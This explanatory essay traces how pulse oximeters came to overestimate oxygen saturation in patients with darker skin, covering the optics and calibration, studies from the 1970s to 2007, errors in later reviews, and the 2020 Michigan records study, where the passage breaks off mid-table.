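# Why systematic errors in trusted measurement instruments stay hidden for decades

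## What a pulse oximeter measures and how skin pigment can shift its reading

A systematic error is the part of a measurement's error that has the same direction and size on average, so repeating the measurement does not remove it. Some such errors have lasted for decades in instruments that people trusted and used daily. A well-documented example is the error in the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that uses light to estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, Tobin and Jubran (2022) recall reporting in 1990 that the device was less accurate in Black patients. Thirty years later, a team at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests already in hospital records. Black patients had dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading about three times as often as White patients. "These results really surprised all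 of us," Michael Sjoding, a lung specialist on the team, told Malcom in *Racially Biased Oxygen Readings Could Be Putting Patients at Risk*. It is puzzling that an error in print by 1990 could still surprise specialists who worked with the device every day in 2020.

Physicists and climate scientists have found the same problem in their instruments, and AI developers now depend on models to score the output of other models. The oximeter is a good first example because a blood sample gives the correct oxygen saturation, and a few lines of algebra show how the oximeter's reading can differ from it.

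### Terms for measurement error

Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. An oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, which is the percentage of the hemoglobin able to carry oxygen that has oxygen bound to it, and this estimate is called SpO2. A laboratory can also measure saturation in blood drawn from an artery, and that result is called SaO2. SaO2 is the more trusted measurement, so it is the reference standard for checking oximeters.

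Suppose a patient's SaO2 is 88% and five oximeter readings in a row give 90, 92, 91, 89 and 93. The scatter of the readings around their average of 91 is random error, and its effect on the average shrinks as more readings are included. The 3-point gap between 91 and 88 is systematic error, which taking more readings would not reduce.

Calibration turns an instrument's raw signal into a reading. If a spring stretches 10 mm under a known weight of 1 kg and 20 mm under 2 kg, the maker of a scale can mark a stretch of 15 mm as 1.5 kg. The same markings are accurate on later scales only if their springs behave like the first one.

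To judge an oximeter, researchers collect many pairs of measurements, subtract SaO2 from SpO2 in each pair and summarize the differences. Take four pairs with differences of 3, 1, 4 and 0 percentage points. Their mean, 2 points, is the bias. Their standard deviation, about 1.6 points, goes by the name of precision, which is confusing, since a low figure is the good one. Tobin and Jubran would rather everyone said mean and standard deviation, because "bias" suggests that an object can hold racial prejudices. The accuracy root mean square, or ARMS, merges the two:

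ARMS = √(bias² + precision²)

For the four pairs, the ARMS is √(4 + 2.5), or about 2.55 points. Regulators approve oximeters based on this figure. An oximeter that always read 2.55 points too high would have the same ARMS as one whose readings scattered by 2.55 points around the true value.

Manufacturers generally claim a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Elron, Bromiker and colleagues (2023) explain in *Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation Measured by Pulse Oximetry in Hypoxemia. Part 1* that about one reading in twenty is therefore off by 4 points or more, and that a display of 90% is compatible with a true saturation anywhere from 86 to 94%. Much of this spread comes from lasting differences between people's fingers. A finger that reads 3 points high today will probably read high tomorrow, but in group statistics that person's systematic error looks like random scatter.

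The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the instrument fails to flag. If 100 blood samples have an SaO2 below 88% and the oximeter displayed 92% or more for 12 of them, the rate is 12%. The Michigan team instead calculated the share of readings between 92 and 96% that went with an SaO2 below 88%, which was 12% in Black patients and 4% in White patients.

Small differences in bias and spread can produce gaps of this size. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) used pooled figures from earlier studies, with a bias of 1.16 points and a standard deviation of 4.48 for Black patients, compared with 0.44 and 3.80 for White patients. Assuming normally distributed errors, they calculated that when the display reads 94%, the chance that SaO2 is below 88% is 14% for Black patients and 7% for White patients. By the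 same formula, the larger bias alone would raise the 7% to about 10%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to about 11%.

### From two colors of light to a percentage

Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, presented the pulse oximeter in 1974 (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024, *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*). The usual clip holds two light-emitting diodes (LEDs) on one side of the finger and a light detector on the other. One emits red light with a wavelength of about 660 nanometers (nm), and the other emits infrared light, often at 940 nm.

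Hemoglobin changes color as it gives up its oxygen. In the figures that Narayana Swamy, Liu and colleagues used for a 2024 simulation at the University of Nottingham, hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs red light about ten times as strongly as hemoglobin with oxygen (17.27 against 1.71 per centimeter). In infrared light at 940 nm, hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more, though the difference is smaller (6.50 against 3.71). Comparing absorption at the two wavelengths therefore shows how much of the hemoglobin has lost its oxygen.

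Most of the light that a finger absorbs never meets arterial blood, however. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb a more or less steady amount. The arteries swell with each heartbeat and absorb a little extra, so the light at the detector dips in time with the pulse. These pulsations make up only 2 to 5% of the total absorption, according to Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. Engineers call the pulsing part of the signal AC and the steady part DC, after alternating and direct current. For each color the oximeter's software divides the first by the second, and then it divides the red result by the infrared one. The outcome is the "ratio of ratios":

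R = (AC660 / DC660) / (AC940 / DC940)

If the red signal swings by 2% with each heartbeat and the infrared signal by 4%, R is 0.5. When the patient's blood oxygen falls, the red swing grows relative to the infrared one and R rises.

R still has to become a percentage. For this, manufacturers recruit healthy volunteers and have them breathe air with less and less oxygen, so that their SaO2 falls in steps from 100% to about 70%. At each step they record R and draw arterial blood. A curve through the resulting pairs is the calibration curve, which the oximeter stores as a look-up table. A common textbook version is a straight line:

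SpO2 = 110 − 25 × R

On this line, an R of 0.4 corresponds to 100% saturation and an R of 1 to 85%. Real devices differ in geometry and wavelengths, so each model needs its own curve. Manufacturers do not publish these curves, according to *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*.

### Why pigment ought to cancel

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, sits in the outer skin layer and does not pulse. On a first analysis, it should therefore not affect the reading, and the algebra behind R supports this.

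The Beer–Lambert law describes how light fades in an absorbing material: its intensity falls exponentially with the concentration of the absorber and with the distance traveled. In the form that Al-Halawani and colleagues give in their review, with melanin split off as a term of its own, the light reaching the detector is

I = I0 × exp(−M − G − ε × C × l)

I0 is the light entering the finger, M is the absorption by melanin, and G is the loss through scattering. ε is how strongly the blood absorbs light at that wavelength, C is the concentration of hemoglobin, and l is the path length, the distance the light travels as it bounces through the tissue.

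Between two heartbeats the detector receives an intensity I_D, and at the height of the beat a lower one, I_S. Over that fraction of a second only C changes, by an amount ΔC. Dividing one intensity by the other removes I0, M and G, since they are the same in both:

I_D / I_S = exp(ε × ΔC × l)

For a small pulse, the relative swing, AC/DC, is therefore roughly ε × ΔC × l, which has no melanin term. If the red light passing through pale skin swings between 100 and 102 units, skin that lets through half as much light reduces those values to 50 and 51, and the swing is still 2%.

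Dividing the red swing by the infrared one removes ΔC as well:

R = (ε660 × l660) / (ε940 × l940)

The absorbing strength of blood is a mixture, ε = ε_O × SaO2 + ε_D × (1 − SaO2), where ε_O belongs to hemoglobin with oxygen and ε_D to hemoglobin without it. Putting this mixture into the equation for R and solving for the saturation gives

SaO2 = (ε_D660 − R × k × ε_D940) / (R × k × (ε_O940 − ε_D940) + ε_D660 − ε_O660)

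with k = l940 / l660, the ratio of the two path lengths. Physicists know the four absorbing strengths from laboratory work, and the oximeter supplies R. That leaves k, which no one can measure in an individual patient.

### Where the cancellation breaks down

The two path lengths differ, although the simplest version of the theory treats them as equal and so sets k to 1. Blaney, Sassaroli and Fantini (2024), in *Critical analysis of the relationship between arterial saturation and the ratio-of-ratios*, worked backward from a widely used calibration line and found that it implies a k of about 0.65. Calibration on volunteers corrects for this without anyone having to know k, but only if k is the same in everybody. However, k varies with the make-up of the finger, and the calibration curve, as Elron and colleagues point out, contains only the volunteers' average.

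With the Nottingham absorption figures, the formula gives a saturation of 85.5% when R is 1 and k is 0.65. In a person whose k is 0.75, the same R means a saturation of 82.1%, but the oximeter would display about 85% in both cases.

The proof that melanin cancels also assumes that M is a single number for all the light of one color. But a red LED emits a band of wavelengths, roughly 20 to 50 nm wide at half its peak strength, and melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more than the longer ones. In an invented example, half of the red light is at 650 nm, where the pulse makes it swing by 2.4%, and half is at 670 nm, where it swings by 1.6%. The detector registers a swing of 2%. If melanin then lets through 40% of the 650 nm light and 60% of the 670 nm light, more of the remaining light is at 670 nm, and the swing drops to 1.92%. R falls by 4%, and a reading of 85% becomes 86%, although the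 blood has not changed.

This account also implies that the error should be small in well-oxygenated patients and grow as oxygen drops, which is the pattern clinical studies have found. Around 660 nm, absorption by deoxygenated hemoglobin falls steeply as the wavelength increases, while absorption by oxygenated hemoglobin hardly changes. A shift in the red light's wavelength therefore matters more when more of the hemoglobin lacks oxygen.

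In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) tested whether pigment skews readings by shifting the center wavelength of an LED's light. They used lasers for comparison because a laser's band is so narrow that pigment can barely shift it. They first pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put a glass slide with nail polish in the light path. The polish shifted the center of a red LED's light by about 7 nm. The LED oximeter then read too high at low saturations, while the laser oximeter's readings did not change. They then lowered the blood oxygen of nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin, and compared two commercial LED devices with laser prototypes.

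| Device | Bias, dark skin | Bias, light skin | ARMS, dark skin | ARMS, light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 3.07 | 2.27 | 4.10 | 3.42 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 3.25 | 1.03 | 3.96 | 2.33 |
| Laser prototypes | 0.26 | −0.01 | 1.67 | 2.08 |

The gap between the skin groups nearly disappeared with lasers. But the test had only eighteen people, and four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototypes. The Rad-97 also read more than 2 points high on light skin, so most of its bias in this test came from something other than the difference in pigment.

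A simulation provides independent support. In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) modeled the same finger with laser and LED light. With lasers, the calibration curve was identical at every melanin level, but with LEDs it grew steeper as melanin increased. The error rose with the width of the LED's wavelength band.

### What researchers still dispute

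In other models, the error comes from the path lengths. In *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*, Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou (2024) of City, University of London simulated photons of exactly 660 and 940 nm passing through a finger. Because each light source had a single wavelength, melanin could not skew its spectrum, yet the calibration curves still differed between skins. A 10-point fall in saturation moved R by 0.39 in light skin but only 0.20 in dark skin. When they applied the common calibration line to the dark-skin values, the average bias was 9.3 points, compared with 3.3 points for Black patients in the Michigan data. They find reassurance in the ratio of dark-skin to light-skin bias, which was 5.5 in the model and 6.6 in the patients. This is weak support because the patients' light-skin bias was only half a point, and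 raising it by 0.3 points would reduce their ratio to about 4.

The Nottingham group ran a similar simulation and found no effect of skin tone when the light passed through the finger, as it does in an ordinary clip. They found an effect only when the source and detector sat side by side and the detector picked up reflected light, as in forehead sensors, and it faded as the two moved further apart. The results may disagree because only two arteries pulse in the Nottingham model, while all the blood in the skin pulses in the London model, half of it in veins. Blaney and Fantini single out the London group's choice as a possible source of conflicting results.

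Narayana Swamy and colleagues had also tested commercial oximeters on an artificial pulse behind filters of synthetic melanin, and none of the devices read too high. This result seems at odds with the nail polish experiment. How much it counts against the LED explanation depends on whether the artificial pulse absorbed light across the red band the way blood does. If it did not, the test could not have detected the effect of a shift in the spectrum.

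Animal work has not shown which of the two mechanisms is responsible either. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, used Hampshire pigs, which have dark and pale skin on the same body, so the same blood flows under both. The red signal responded less to changes in oxygen under dark skin. Their sensor used LEDs and measured reflected light, so either mechanism could have produced the result.

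The evidence for a difference between skin groups is much stronger than the evidence for its cause. In a British study summarized in HealthDay's *higher peripheral oxygen saturation measures seen with darker skin tone*, oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average on darker skin. The difference is relative, because oximeters can read too low on all skin and still read higher on dark skin. Abella's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* (2025) reports this pattern, on average, in the EquiOx trial. The width of the LED band now has the best evidence as a cause, but nobody has shown how much of the clinical error it explains. Path lengths may also contribute, as may the weaker signal that reaches the detector through dark skin, which makes readings more scattered.

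Whatever the optical cause of the error, the choice of calibration volunteers determines which patients get wrong readings. About 85% of the people in a typical American calibration study have light skin, so the calibration curve fits light skin best. Benner and colleagues conclude that a mostly dark-skinned sample would reverse the error, so that oximeters would read too low on light-skinned patients and set off false alarms. A more balanced sample divides the error differently between the groups, but their curves still differ.

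### One measured number, several unknowns

At each moment, the oximeter's software calculates saturation from a single number, R. But R also depends on the path lengths and on the spectrum of the light that gets through the skin. The calibration curve assumes that these are the same in the patient as they were in the volunteers, and the patient's signal can't show when that assumption is wrong. Carbon monoxide poisoning can cause a misleading reading for the same reason. Hemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide absorbs red light much as oxygen-rich hemoglobin does, and the curve comes from volunteers who had very little of it, so the oximeter can show a normal saturation for a poisoned patient.

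The discrepancy from skin pigment is smaller and harder to suspect. Two patients may both have an R of 0.72, which the common calibration line converts to 92%. One has an SaO2 of 92%, and the other, whose skin differs from the volunteers', has an SaO2 of 89%. Both displays show a steady 92% with a clean pulse signal, so someone has to draw arterial blood to tell the two patients apart.

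## What was published about the error before 2020, and why little followed

An ordinary pulse oximeter derives saturation from a single number, R. The ear oximeter that Hewlett-Packard introduced in late 1974 used eight measurements, and the company's engineers openly addressed skin color. At least one manufacturer therefore knew about the problem before pulse oximeters became common in hospitals.

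### Eight wavelengths and a mixed group of volunteers

The instrument shone light of eight wavelengths, from 650 to 1,050 nm, through the ear and measured what fraction came out at each. An ear contains many light-absorbing substances besides blood. As Merrick and Hayes (1976), in *Continuous, Non-Invasive Measurements of Arterial Blood Oxygen Levels*, explain, experiments had shown that eight wavelengths were enough to separate them. The instrument combined the results like this:

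Saturation = 100 × (A0 + A1 log T1 + … + A8 log T8) / (B0 + B1 log T1 + … + B8 log T8)

T1 to T8 are the fractions of light that get through the ear, and the A's and B's are constants. The engineers required A1 to A8 to add up to zero, and likewise B1 to B8, so an equal loss of light at every wavelength cancels out. To deal with melanin's uneven absorption, they relied on fitting the constants to blood samples from volunteers chosen to cover a broad range of racial backgrounds.

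Merrick and Hayes published their results separately for Black and non-Black volunteers. About a third of the pairs of measurements (248 of 724) came from Black volunteers. The standard deviation was 2.08 points for Black volunteers and 1.55 for the others, and it was larger for Black volunteers in every range of oxygen saturation. Merrick and Hayes still wrote that the accuracy held regardless of skin pigmentation. They did not report the average error for each group, so their figures cannot rule out a systematic error.

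They also knew that a filter whose wavelength was off by half a nanometer could put the reading off by as much as 8%, so the company measured the filters in every instrument and adjusted the constants to match.

Later tests suggested that the ear oximeter had skin-related errors. *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy* (Cabanas, Fuentes-Guajardo and colleagues, 2022) lists a 1976 study by Saunders of three ear oximeters, including this one. The study reported low readings in dark-skinned people, though only five of its 52 healthy subjects were of African ancestry. In 1991 Zeballos and Weisman tested the Hewlett-Packard instrument and an early pulse oximeter, the Biox II, on 33 young Black men exercising at simulated altitudes. According to *Effects of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximeter Accuracy at Low Saturation* (Bickler and colleagues, 2005), the men's SaO2 was between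 75 and 84% at 4,000 meters, where the Hewlett-Packard instrument read 4.8 points too low on average and the Biox 9.8 points too high. Zeballos and Weisman tested no white volunteers and compared these errors with those others had reported in white people.

Both errors are large. A reading that is too low leads to unnecessary oxygen or a blood test, but one that is too high makes a patient in danger look safe.

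The ear oximeter weighed 37 pounds and cost $8,200. Its probe heated the ear to 41°C, and staff had to rub the ear for about 15 seconds before attaching the probe. A pulse oximeter needed only a small clip. *History of blood gas analysis. VI. Oximetry* credits the pulse oximeter with avoiding the need for calibration. Staff didn't have to calibrate it at the bedside, but it still depended on its factory calibration.

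Meir Kryger, a sleep physician, remembers that when the new devices came out, he asked the engineers for calibration data, as had once been normal, but they would no longer share it. "They were black boxes hidden with proprietary algorithms," he says in a passage of Amy Moran-Thomas's later essay that UMBC reproduces. For years, clinical tests of the first pulse oximeters used the old instrument as the standard for comparison, according to Hewlett Packard History's *Playing by Ear*.

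### Studies of patients, 1985 to 1993

Independent researchers therefore had to measure the error themselves, by comparing oximeter readings with measurements from blood samples. Most of the sample sizes and results that follow come from the 2023 review by Al-Halawani and colleagues.

Wang and Poh tested the Biox III in 1985 on 31 patients, all with pigmented skin, and concluded that its readings were close to the blood values. In 1987 Emery studied premature infants, and the account in Cabanas and colleagues implies that readings were falsely high in those with dark skin. A year later, Gabrielczyk and Buist compared readings in 21 patients after heart surgery. Four of the 21 had pigmented skin, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

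Also in 1988, Cecil and colleagues tested two devices on 152 patients, of whom 136 were white, 15 Black and one Asian. Across 329 pairs of measurements, the Nellcor N-100 read 0.59 points too high on average and the Ohmeda 3700 read 0.31 points too low. The researchers called both errors statistically significant but clinically insignificant. Yet a single reading on the Nellcor could be almost 7 points too high or 6 too low.

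In 1989, Ries tested a larger sample of 187 lung patients, 67 of whom Cabanas and colleagues count as dark-skinned. He graded their skin color against the Munsell chart and found both of his ear oximeters, the Biox III and the Hewlett-Packard, slightly less accurate on darker skin.

Jubran and Tobin's 1990 study came closest to a decision doctors make every day. A patient on a ventilator needs enough oxygen, but too much is harmful, so doctors turn the supply up or down until the oximeter shows a target value. To find out which target is safe, Jubran and Tobin studied 54 ventilated patients, 29 Black and 25 white. They defined safe as an arterial oxygen pressure above 60 mmHg, which normally corresponds to a saturation of roughly 90%.

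Tobin and Jubran recall that an oximeter target of 92% was safe for 91.7% of the white patients but only 50% of the Black patients, who needed a target of 95%. The average errors differed far less. The oximeters read 3.3 points too high in Black patients (standard deviation 2.7) and 2.2 points too high in white patients (standard deviation 1.8).

Jubran and Tobin suspected that manufacturers had calibrated pulse oximeters mostly on white people, and they recommended collecting data on Black patients to improve the algorithms. Thirty-one years later they knew of no manufacturer that had tried. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a 2024 paper, describes an intensive-care study from this period, evidently theirs, in which the error was larger in Black patients but did not rise with the grade of skin color. This is some evidence against pigment being the whole explanation,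 although skin color was judged by eye and graded only as "light", "moderately dark" or "very dark".

In Cahan's laboratory study the same year, volunteers breathed air with little oxygen. The average error was 5.1 points in six Black volunteers and 1.9 points in 22 white ones, and the difference was clearest below a saturation of 80%. The size of that gap is very uncertain because one group had only six people and the standard deviations were about 5 points in both groups.

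In 1993 Lee compared 22 Chinese, 6 Malay and 5 Indian patients in intensive care and found that pulse oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation more in the Malay and Indian patients. Readings were also less accurate in patients with high bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, so the effects of illness and skin color were hard to separate. Around the same time, a committee of the Ontario Ministry of Health reported unacceptable errors in people with pigmented skin at low saturation. In a literature review, Severinghaus and Kelleher collected several reports of readings 3 to 5 points too high in Black patients. Bickler and colleagues describe these reports as anecdotal.

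### Could the studies that found nothing have found something?

Several careful researchers looked for a difference in oximeter accuracy by skin color and did not find one. Bothma's 1996 study, the most thorough on dark skin, tested 100 critically ill, darkly pigmented adults. He measured their skin color with an instrument that records reflected light, a much better method than judging by eye. The average error on three oximeters ranged from −1.0 to +1.2 percentage points, and he concluded that pigment does not impair accuracy. In 1997, Avant reported no difference among 50 critically ill children, 15 of them dark-skinned.

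In 1998 Adler compared 34 patients with dark skin, 101 with intermediate skin and 143 with light skin in an emergency department. The oximeters read 2.2 points too high on dark skin and 2.5 points too high on light skin, a small difference that was the reverse of the expected pattern. In 2017 Foglia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin pigmentation in infants with low blood oxygen, according to the abstract of *The Effect of Skin Pigmentation on the Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry*.

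What these results rule out depends on who was in the study and how much the readings scattered. The table gives rough 95% margins, calculated from the published standard deviations as if each patient had contributed one pair of measurements.

| Study | Dark-skinned patients | Lighter-skinned patients | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Poh, 1985 | 31 | 0 | no comparison |
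| Gabrielczyk and Buist, 1988 | 4 | 17 | ±1.9 points |
| Bothma, 1996 | 100 | 0 | no comparison |
| Adler, 1998 | 34 | 143 | ±1.5 points |
| Foglia, 2017 | 14 | 21 | ±1.4 to ±1.7 points |

Neither Wang and Poh nor Bothma included a light-skinned group, so neither could measure a difference between groups. Bothma did show that three oximeters had small average errors in dark-skinned patients. But an oximeter that is accurate on average for dark skin may read a percentage point too low on light skin, in which case the same reading still means less oxygen in the darker-skinned patient.

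Adler's study is the best of the five. It makes an average gap of 2 or 3 points on those devices unlikely, but it does not rule out a gap of 1 point. Jubran and Tobin found a gap of 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 on the same calculation, so chance alone could easily account for the difference between the two results. Even a gap of about a point affects how often an oximeter misses dangerously low oxygen levels.

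Adler also noticed that the oximeters had trouble getting a good signal about twice as often in dark-skinned patients. According to Cabanas and colleagues, he and his coauthors attributed this to observer bias, meaning that the staff judging the signal may have expected problems on dark skin.

### Lowering the oxygen on purpose

Few hospital patients have very low oxygen, and doctors treat them quickly, so studies of ordinary patients include little data from the range where the error is largest. Bickler worked in a laboratory that had tested oximeters for years on healthy volunteers, at saturations as low as 50%. He and his colleagues had occasionally seen unusually high readings in some but not all deeply pigmented volunteers, and they designed a study to test whether skin color was the reason.

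They recruited 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin, lowered their oxygen in steps and tested three oximeters. When SaO2 was between 60 and 70%, the devices read 3.56 points too high on dark skin and 0.37 points too high on light skin, according to the abstract of their paper. The error grew roughly in proportion to the fall in oxygen. The dark-skinned group's readings were shifted upward but were no more scattered than the light-skinned group's, whereas Jubran and Tobin had seen extra scatter in patients.

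The size of the gap depended on the device:

| Oximeter | Gap between dark and light skin at 60–70% SaO2 | Where the gap was significant |
|---|---|---|
| Nonin | 2.35 points | below 70% |
| Novametrix | 3.38 points | below 90% |
| Nellcor | 4.30 points | at all saturations |

Bickler and colleagues wrote that if all oximeters turned out to have such an error, users should get warning labels, possibly with correction factors. Their own results show that correction factors would have been awkward, because each model would need its own, the factor would have to change with the saturation, and one based on the group average would be wrong for the deeply pigmented people whose readings were accurate. A warning label would have avoided these problems. The researchers also foresaw that manufacturers who tested more dark-skinned volunteers would get worse accuracy figures and might not win approval.

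Two years later, the same laboratory published a larger study, *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (Feiner and colleagues, 2007). It included 19 men and 17 women, of whom 17 had dark skin, seven intermediate and twelve light. Three oximeters were each tested with a clip and with an adhesive sensor. Every combination except the Masimo Radical with its adhesive sensor read too high on dark and intermediate skin, by 2.4 to 3.6 points when SaO2 was between 70 and 80%, and by 4.5 to 4.9 points when it was between 60 and 70%. On the same dark-skinned volunteers at low oxygen, readings from different devices could differ by up to 10 points.

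These experiments are stronger evidence than the hospital studies because the researchers controlled the oxygen level and tested large enough groups to be useful. Their weakness is that the volunteers were healthy. EMCrit, a critical-care website, also criticizes the 2005 study for including only people with very light or very dark skin, most of them men. The 2007 study partly corrected both problems. Feiner and colleagues concluded that clinicians should keep the error in mind when saturation is below 80%, and that researchers needed to confirm it in patients.

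Little confirmation came in the next decade. Among 837 emergency patients, 577 of them African American, Witting and Scharf found readings 0.8 points higher in African Americans who did not have low oxygen. In 2018 Ebmeier reported a difference of 2.4 points between light and dark skin among 394 intensive-care patients. The Masimo oximeters read too low and the Philips oximeters too high.

Murphy and Omar, by contrast, found no effect of pigment in 146 intensive-care patients and attributed the errors to severe illness and low blood pressure. Only six of their patients had light skin. Smith and Hofmeyr used a portable fingertip oximeter and a bedside one, and saw no trend across 220 surgical and intensive-care patients of all skin types. They report a single set of agreement figures for the two devices, which suggests they compared the oximeters with each other. If so, any error the two shared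 would have canceled out.

### How later papers retold the results

Summaries of this work made it hard to learn what it found. Those of Cecil's study are the most confusing. A table by Al-Halawani and colleagues lists the Ohmeda as more accurate in Black patients, but Plaisime (2023), in *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, cites the same study as showing that oximeters were less accurate on darker skin. Cabanas and colleagues describe a loss of accuracy in dark-skinned patients for one device, then explain in the next sentence why accuracy in these patients was greater.

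The abstract of Cecil's paper compares the two devices but gives no result by skin color, so it does not settle the matter. The three accounts would be consistent if the Ohmeda did better than the Nellcor in Black patients, but that is a guess. In the abstract, "clinically insignificant" refers to each device's average error over all 152 patients, nine tenths of whom were white, so the phrase is not evidence that a difference between skin groups was harmless.

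Other mistakes are smaller. One review gives Adler's sample as 278 patients, while the other gives it as 284 in a table and 298 in the text. Al-Halawani and colleagues count Adler and Foglia among 22 studies that found overestimation in darker skin, although their table lists both as finding no effect. Cabanas and colleagues write that Bickler's volunteers breathed a mixture containing carbon monoxide, which is poisonous. The laboratory's next study used carbon dioxide. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a 2022 paper, credits Bickler with the first report of the error in healthy dark-skinned volunteers, although Zeballos and Weisman's paper appeared fourteen years before Bickler's.

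The two reviews also overlook different studies. Cabanas and colleagues searched three databases systematically but do not list Cahan. Al-Halawani and colleagues include Cahan in their table but omit Zeballos and Weisman, Avant, and Emery. Reviewers studying this specific subject after 2020 could not easily assemble the whole record, and a doctor with a general interest in oximeters in 2010 had even less chance of doing so.

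### Mixed, harmless or unknown?

There were some grounds for thinking the evidence was mixed. Bickler and colleagues themselves began by citing controlled studies of 380 people that had found no significant pigment-related error at normal saturation. A simple count of studies still shows disagreement. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a 2024 systematic review, reports that 30 of 44 studies found more overestimation in people with darker skin, one found less, and the rest found no clear difference. It also reports that the gap was often small and that many of the older devices are now obsolete.

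But such a count gives Gabrielczyk and Buist's four pigmented patients the same weight as Bickler's experiment. It also mixes results at normal saturation, where theory predicts a small error, with results at low saturation, where theory predicts a large one. Separating them removes much of the conflict. By 2007 the laboratory studies that compared people with different skin pigmentation at low saturation agreed on the direction of the error, but its size in ordinary patients and how much it varied between devices were still uncertain. That uncertainty was a good reason to do a larger study, so it can't explain why nobody did one for so long.

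The belief that the error was harmless is a better-supported explanation. The strongest results came from saturations below 80%, and a patient at 75% is in serious danger whatever the oximeter shows. As EMCrit points out, clinicians already distrusted oximeters at such levels and were unlikely to treat a patient differently at 72% than at 75%. Feiner and colleagues had themselves emphasized the range below 80%, and Cabanas and colleagues later summarized their work as finding that the inaccuracy was reasonably small above 80%.

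However, the same experiments also gave reason for concern in the ordinary range. According to EMCrit, the Nellcor device overestimated saturation by about 2 points on dark skin when saturation was below 90%, and doctors may well treat a patient who shows 91% differently from one who shows 89%. Jubran and Tobin found more direct evidence of a problem, as half of their Black patients were short of oxygen at a reading that doctors considered safe. Readers could call the error harmless only if they considered its average size and ignored how often it misled doctors who were deciding on treatment.

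Commentators after 2020 tend to attribute the limited follow-up to a lack of awareness. Lui (2024) writes in *Cool Tool* that experts had known for decades but the problem "just wasn't widely known". *Update on the management of acute respiratory failure*, a 2023 review, also says that researchers did not pursue the matter until recently. In a 2022 interview with Kryger, Medical Technology describes the studies as petering out after the 1980s. That is too early, since papers appeared from 1990 to 1998, but a lull did follow. Cabanas and colleagues list only two papers between Adler in 1998 and Bickler in 2005, one of them about henna.

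Citation counts allow a rough comparison of these papers. By early 2022, Bickler's paper had about 131 citations, seventeen years after it appeared, and the 2020 Michigan study had 111 after two years. A 1988 paper by Mendelson on sensor design had 181. It remarks that skin pigment does not seem to affect accuracy, although all seven of its volunteers were white. Many of its citations probably concern the sensor, but they also pointed readers to a paper containing that remark.

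Still, the work had a respectable 131 citations, and specialists knew of it. Jubran and Tobin published in *Chest*, a leading journal for lung doctors, and wrote the pulse oximetry chapter in a 1998 textbook on intensive care monitoring. The American regulator had begun to suggest more varied test groups by 2005. Manufacturers knew as well. Nonin's *Clinical Evidence*, a company document, summarizes an oximeter test on 36 volunteers with the same devices and skin groups as Feiner's.

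The most plausible explanation is that different people failed to act for different reasons. Researchers and manufacturers who knew the experiments could regard the error as a problem of extreme conditions, so they had little reason to warn the nurses and doctors who used the devices. Most of those users never heard of it. This is an inference from published work, because nobody seems to have surveyed clinicians before 2020 about what they knew. Jubran and Tobin's finding would have concerned them most, because it was about a number on the display that they used every day. It was based on 54 patients, and neither review lists a larger study before 2020 that repeated the test.

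## The 2020 rediscovery and the size of the error today

In August 2020, Boston Review published *How a Popular Medical Device Encodes Racial Bias*, an essay by Amy Moran-Thomas, an anthropologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She had become curious about the oximeter after COVID-19 struck her family that year, and she knew that light-sensing devices can work poorly on dark skin. After weeks of research and many conversations with health workers, she concluded that researchers had documented the error but most doctors did not know about it. The essay met strong pushback at first, according to the MIT Department of Anthropology.

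Sjoding, the Michigan lung specialist, was one of the doctors who did not know. He told Sulaiman in *The pulse oximeter problem* (2026) that his training on oximeters had covered cold fingers, low blood pressure and nail polish. Early in the pandemic, his hospital in Ann Arbor took in COVID-19 patients from overwhelmed hospitals around Detroit, and far more of them than usual were Black. The patients were so ill that staff often drew arterial blood, which let doctors compare the oximeter reading with the blood test. An oximeter might show 98% when the blood test came back at 88%. Several doctors on the unit had noticed such cases before they learned of the old studies.

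Deborah Chasman, the publisher of Boston Review, writes that Moran-Thomas's essay caught the attention of the Michigan doctors. She was writing to raise money, but the doctors' paper supports her account. Its first reference is the essay, and its second is Bickler's 2005 experiment.

### A search through stored readings

Sjoding and four colleagues published their results as a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2020. They used existing hospital records and did not recruit anyone or test a device. They searched the records for pairs of oximeter readings and blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other, and kept only blood tests in which the laboratory had measured the saturation directly.

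One set of records came from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients who received extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020. The other came from 7,342 white and 1,050 Black patients in intensive care at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Together they contained about 48,000 pairs. The team looked for occult hypoxemia, now often called hidden hypoxemia, which they defined as an SaO2 below 88% while the oximeter showed 92 to 96%.

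| Records | Hidden hypoxemia, Black patients | Hidden hypoxemia, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

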